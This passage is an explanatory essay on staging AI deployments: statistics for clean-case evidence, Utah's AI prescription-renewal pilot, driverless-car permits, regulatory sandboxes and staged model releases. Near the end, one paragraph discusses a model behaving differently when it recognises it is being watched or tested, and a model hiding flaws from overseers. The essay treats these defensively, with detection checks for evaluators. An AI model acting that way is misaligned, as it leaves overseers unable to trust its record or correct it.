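(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

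After n cases with no failures, an overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three".

| Clean cases | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If Doctronic's first 250 patients had no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, there would be about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients, and this time a doctor would see each case only after the prescription had gone out. If only approvals count, a 72% approval rate leaves 180 renewals from 250 requests, and the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%.

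The evidence is still useful after one failure. The upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, so with one failure in 250 cases, the rate could be as high as 1.9%.

The cases also have to be independent. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI misunderstands a patient's medical history, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. Suppose 250 prescriptions come from 100 patients, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.4. The 250 prescriptions then count as only about 156 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

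The system has to stay the same too. Another of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found it too cautious. That may well help patients, but approving people the old version would have refused requires new evidence about those people.

### Setting the conditions before the start

The Doctronic agreement lists its benchmarks but gives no pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether a 91% agreement rate was a success. That rate would have fallen short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, which plans to renew psychiatric prescriptions.

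Legion's numbers remain untested. As of 2 December 2026, the company had raised $17 million and still planned to start its pilot that year (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*).

Utah has become more explicit about what it expects. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the rules for pilots in which AI starts a treatment, such as Nolla Health's acne service. At first, two independent doctors approve each prescription. To advance, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make it refuse or call a doctor. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and return to human review of every case.

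A poor system can reach the pass mark by luck. If the mark is agreement above 98% on 250 cases, a system can have no more than four disagreements. A system whose true agreement rate is 99% would pass about 89% of the time, and one whose true rate is 97% would pass about 13% of the time. But if the weaker system is retested on 250 new cases after each failure, it has about a 50% chance of passing within five attempts. The overseer should decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and count the cases from every attempt.

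Setting the conditions early also protects against an overseer relaxing them because it wants the deployment to succeed. After a year of work on a service that patients like, 96% can seem close enough to 98%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, missing a benchmark "stops the advance". This is a good rule, but it works only if the agreement states what counts as missing a benchmark.

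### Widening, holding or withdrawing

Utah's first pilot has advanced little. In July 2026, nine months after the parties signed the agreement, doctors were still approving every renewal. The office also changed the condition for leaving the first phase, which was originally 250 prescriptions across all drugs. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

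This is a big improvement because the drug list includes both blood thinners and hay fever tablets, and a hundred correct renewals of the tablets provide almost no evidence about renewals of blood thinners. The list has at least nine classes of drug. If each class were a group, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups could advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and flecainide (which treats irregular heart rhythms).

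Eleven of the medical licensing board's 14 members had urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That was a reasonable defence of the first phase but can't justify the second, in which the prescription goes out before a doctor sees the case. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

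The most important decisions still depend on data from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent evaluation. Accounts also differ on how many cases will be reviewed in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check 10% of cases, while the agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000. If they checked only 100 and found no serious errors, the serious error rate could still be as high as 3%, compared with 0.3% if they checked all 1,000 and found none.

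The office will have less time for each pilot as the programme grows. In its slides, it asked the medical board for help with about 40 new proposals, and in October it approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

### Staging the hospital's renewals

The hospital can borrow Utah's sequence and add a trial run in which the AI affects nobody. Suppose its own doctors make a serious error in about 1 in 1,000 renewals, and it wants to be 95% confident that the AI does no worse. A serious error is a recommendation that two independent doctors consider likely to cause serious harm if followed, and it counts even if somebody catches it in time.

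| Stage | Exposure | Evidence needed to advance | If the system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | None; doctors decide as usual without seeing the AI's answer | 500 recommended renewals with no serious error | Fix the cause and restart the count |
| Doctor approves first | 1,000 renewals | No serious error by the AI; doctors catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors | Return to the trial run |
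| Doctor reviews by the next day | 3,000 renewals | No serious error, and 90 days of follow-up | Extend to 4,750 after one error; return to the previous stage after two |
| Random sample | All eligible patients | Monthly review of 10%, plus every complaint and related hospital admission | Return to next-day review |

The results of each stage determine the size of the next. After 1,000 renewals without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If next-day review prevents nine in ten of the resulting harms, a next stage of 3,000 renewals would lead to at most about one harmful error.

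The extension in the third stage matters because a strict rule can reject a good system. If the AI's true rate of serious error is one in 10,000, it has about a 26% chance of making at least one serious error in 3,000 renewals. Allowing it to continue to 4,750 renewals after a single error raises its chance of passing from 74% to about 93%. But it also raises the chance that a system no better than the doctors will pass, from 5% to about 8%. The hospital might reasonably accept that trade if it decides before seeing any results.

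Each group of drugs would go through the stages separately. If blood pressure drugs made up half of the 400 weekly renewals, the 4,500 cases would take about 22 weeks, and the 90 days of follow-up would bring the total to roughly eight months. Rarely prescribed drugs could take years, so the hospital might sensibly leave those to doctors.

### Driverless cars and regulatory sandboxes

California used staged permits for driverless cars before anyone used them for AI prescriptions. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may carry passengers and charge them.

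In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet there. In October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in 2024.

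The stages let officials act quickly, and Waymo could continue because its permits were separate. But officials had widened Cruise's service less than two months before the accident, and they had to rely heavily on Cruise for information about its cars. A pilot also couldn't prove much about deaths. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

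Regulatory sandboxes are less standardised. The regulator and the company agree on a plan for a supervised test, often with some relief from the usual rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial products in 2016, and companies typically tested with a limited number of customers. In some tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser checked the software's recommendations, much as doctors do in Utah. The authority's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) found that about 90% of companies in the first group had continued towards a wider launch. This shows the sandbox helped companies reach the market, but it doesn't show that customers were safer.

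The EU's AI Act requires national sandboxes too, but the July amendment moved the deadline to August 2027. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the system as largely designed but not yet operating. Each test will have a time limit and an agreed plan, and may include use in real conditions. Authorities must report what they learn and, where relevant, recommend changes to the law.

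Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) summarises a comparison of 16 sandboxes in 13 jurisdictions, all of which aim to help regulators learn. Businesses are the largest group of participants wherever data exist, even in programmes open to others. This could distort what regulators learn, because a sandbox full of software companies may produce good evidence about their products but very little about what happens when a small public hospital with two IT staff uses them. The researchers studied who takes part, so their work doesn't show whether sandboxes prevent harm.

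### Staging the most capable models

Developers can also stage access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

This first stage had a different purpose from Utah's. Anthropic already thought the model was dangerous in the wrong hands, so it restricted the release mainly to give defenders a head start. Counting clean cases would have been nearly useless, because carefully chosen organisations behave very differently from criminals. The stage's value depended on how many flaws people could fix before similar abilities spread.

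The early results are mixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws. The reviewers counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. An AI can find a flaw in minutes, but a volunteer may need weeks to repair it. A stage meant to give defenders time should probably end when they have made enough repairs, rather than on a set date.

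In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a stage that limits what a model may do inside the company that built it. He suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

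Limiting this permission makes sense, because a model with a hidden flaw that helps design its successor could pass the flaw on before anyone notices. But waiting is useful only if somebody is investigating. METR's assessment inside Anthropic took eleven weeks, so the proposed waiting period would allow roughly one thorough outside assessment, with little time to repeat it if the results were alarming. A fixed wait also needs a rule for what happens if the evidence is unclear when it ends. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected for a different reason, calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from rules they helped write.

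| Scheme | Limit on exposure | Evidence for advancing | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | 250 prescriptions per drug group with a doctor's approval | Review by doctors; no published pass mark | Still in the first phase in July |
| Driverless cars in California | Separate permits for testing, deployment and passenger service | Test record and safety information, largely from the company | Cruise suspended; Waymo continued |
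| British financial sandbox | Usually a limited number of customers | Results of an agreed test plan | About 90% of the first group moved towards launch |
| EU sandboxes | Limited time under an agreed plan | Varies with the plan | Many not yet operating |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Anthropic's judgement and new safeguards | General release of a similar model after about two months |
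| Amodei's waiting period | No help with building the next model | Risk assessment and outside testing | Proposal only |

### Where staging fails

Some harms are too rare for any pilot of practical size to reveal. At 400 renewals a week, the hospital would need 75 weeks to collect the 30,000 cases that could rule out an error rate of one in 10,000. It can get some evidence faster by running the system on thousands of fictional patients with dangerous drug combinations, and by studying near misses. If only one in 50 missed interactions causes serious harm, the hospital will usually see many missed interactions before the first injury. For the worst outcomes, it's better to remove the possibility, as Utah does by excluding controlled drugs.

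Other harms take too long to appear. A patient whose kidneys are slowly failing might get four renewals that look correct before anyone orders a blood test. The hospital can wait longer between stages, but it could also track an early sign, such as the share of patients who are overdue for a test. If that share rises from 5% to 15% during the pilot, the hospital can respond without waiting for kidney damage to show up.

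A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters. It can still stage what comes before, by offering the model through its own servers, where it can switch the model off, and letting outsiders try to remove its safeguards. Publishing the parameters should then be a separate decision, with stricter conditions than any earlier stage, because it can't be undone.

A small pilot also can't show effects that arise only at scale, as with AI in schools. In medicine, one faulty update could cause the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals on the same morning. Pharmacists might gradually stop questioning renewals once most renewals come from AI. An overseer can learn about some of these effects by introducing a system throughout one town and comparing that town with a similar one without the system. It can also require hospitals to install updates on different days.

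Staging becomes much less reliable if a model behaves differently when people are watching. An instruction such as "a physician will review this" might lead the hospital's model to take less care, or to take more care because it recognises a test. Either way, its record in the early stages would be poor evidence of how it would behave in later ones. The hospital should remove any clue about the stage from the model's instructions and choose cases for review only after the model has answered. It can also compare approval rates for reviewed and unreviewed requests. If the model approved 72% of 1,000 reviewed requests and 80% of 1,000 similar unreviewed ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. These precautions may be enough for a prescription system, but a highly capable model that deliberately hid something could be much harder to catch.

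Companies also have strong commercial reasons to advance. Doctors' reviews cost money at every stage, and a start-up may need to show its investors progress before its funding runs out. Overseers have a stake too. Utah's AI office has a duty to "foster innovation" as well as to protect the public, and a cancelled pilot could look like the office's failure. Publishing pass marks beforehand makes it harder for either side to ignore a bad result. If the evidence isn't ready by a deadline, the deployment should stay at its current stage or shrink.

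### Graduating to the checklist

A deployment can also get stuck in staged oversight after people have learned enough to treat it as routine. But a long record alone doesn't justify ending staged oversight, because someone must be able to turn the evidence into fixed requirements.

One way to test this is to draft a checklist during the last stage and apply it to every failure found so far. If reviewers have recorded 60 failures, mostly minor, and the checklist would have caught 59, they should closely examine the one it missed before anything changes.

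The overseer also needs to know how many kinds of failure are still undiscovered. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a simple estimate:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total failures seen

If 12 of the 60 failures were the only one of their kind, there is about a 20% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, so the deployment is still novel even if its overall error rate is low. If only two were one of a kind, the chance is about 3%, and a checklist becomes much more plausible.

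For the hospital's renewals, a sensible overseer could ask for all of the following:

- Error rates for each known kind of failure, from several hospitals and at least two versions of the model.
- An independent check of the original cases, including ones that the company's doctors approved.
- Follow-up that lasts longer than the slowest serious harm people expect.
- A requirement, a test and a responsible person for each known failure.
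- A chance of less than about 5% that the next failure is of a new kind.

Evidence from several hospitals is valuable, but the average can hide a high error rate at one of them. If five hospitals each have 6,000 clean renewals, the combined 30,000 suggest an error rate below one in 10,000. But the 6,000 renewals at any single hospital rule out only a rate above one in 2,000 there. A hospital with unusual patients or poor records might still need a short trial before it gets the checklist.

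Drug groups can graduate from staged oversight one at a time. Hay fever tablets might be routine after a year, while blood thinners stay in staged oversight. The checklist for the tablets would keep the conditions that made the evidence valid, such as the limit on refills without a visit. Any trigger that ends routine status would send the deployment back for classification.

In Utah, graduation would also require a change in the law or the state's rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions. The office can recommend a permanent rule, but the legislature or the responsible agency has to make it. So a company could run out of time before the evidence is ready, or have good evidence but no permanent rule to move to.

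Utah has outlined four possible long-term arrangements for overseeing medical AI. AI could work under a doctor's supervision, or earn something like a medical licence after a monitored "digital residency". The state could instead require evidence from structured trials, or monitor each system throughout its life for harm, bias and changes in the model. The residency resembles staged oversight, and lifelong monitoring is closer to a checklist with triggers. The state could therefore use the residency for a new kind of system and switch to monitoring once several systems of that kind had passed the residency.
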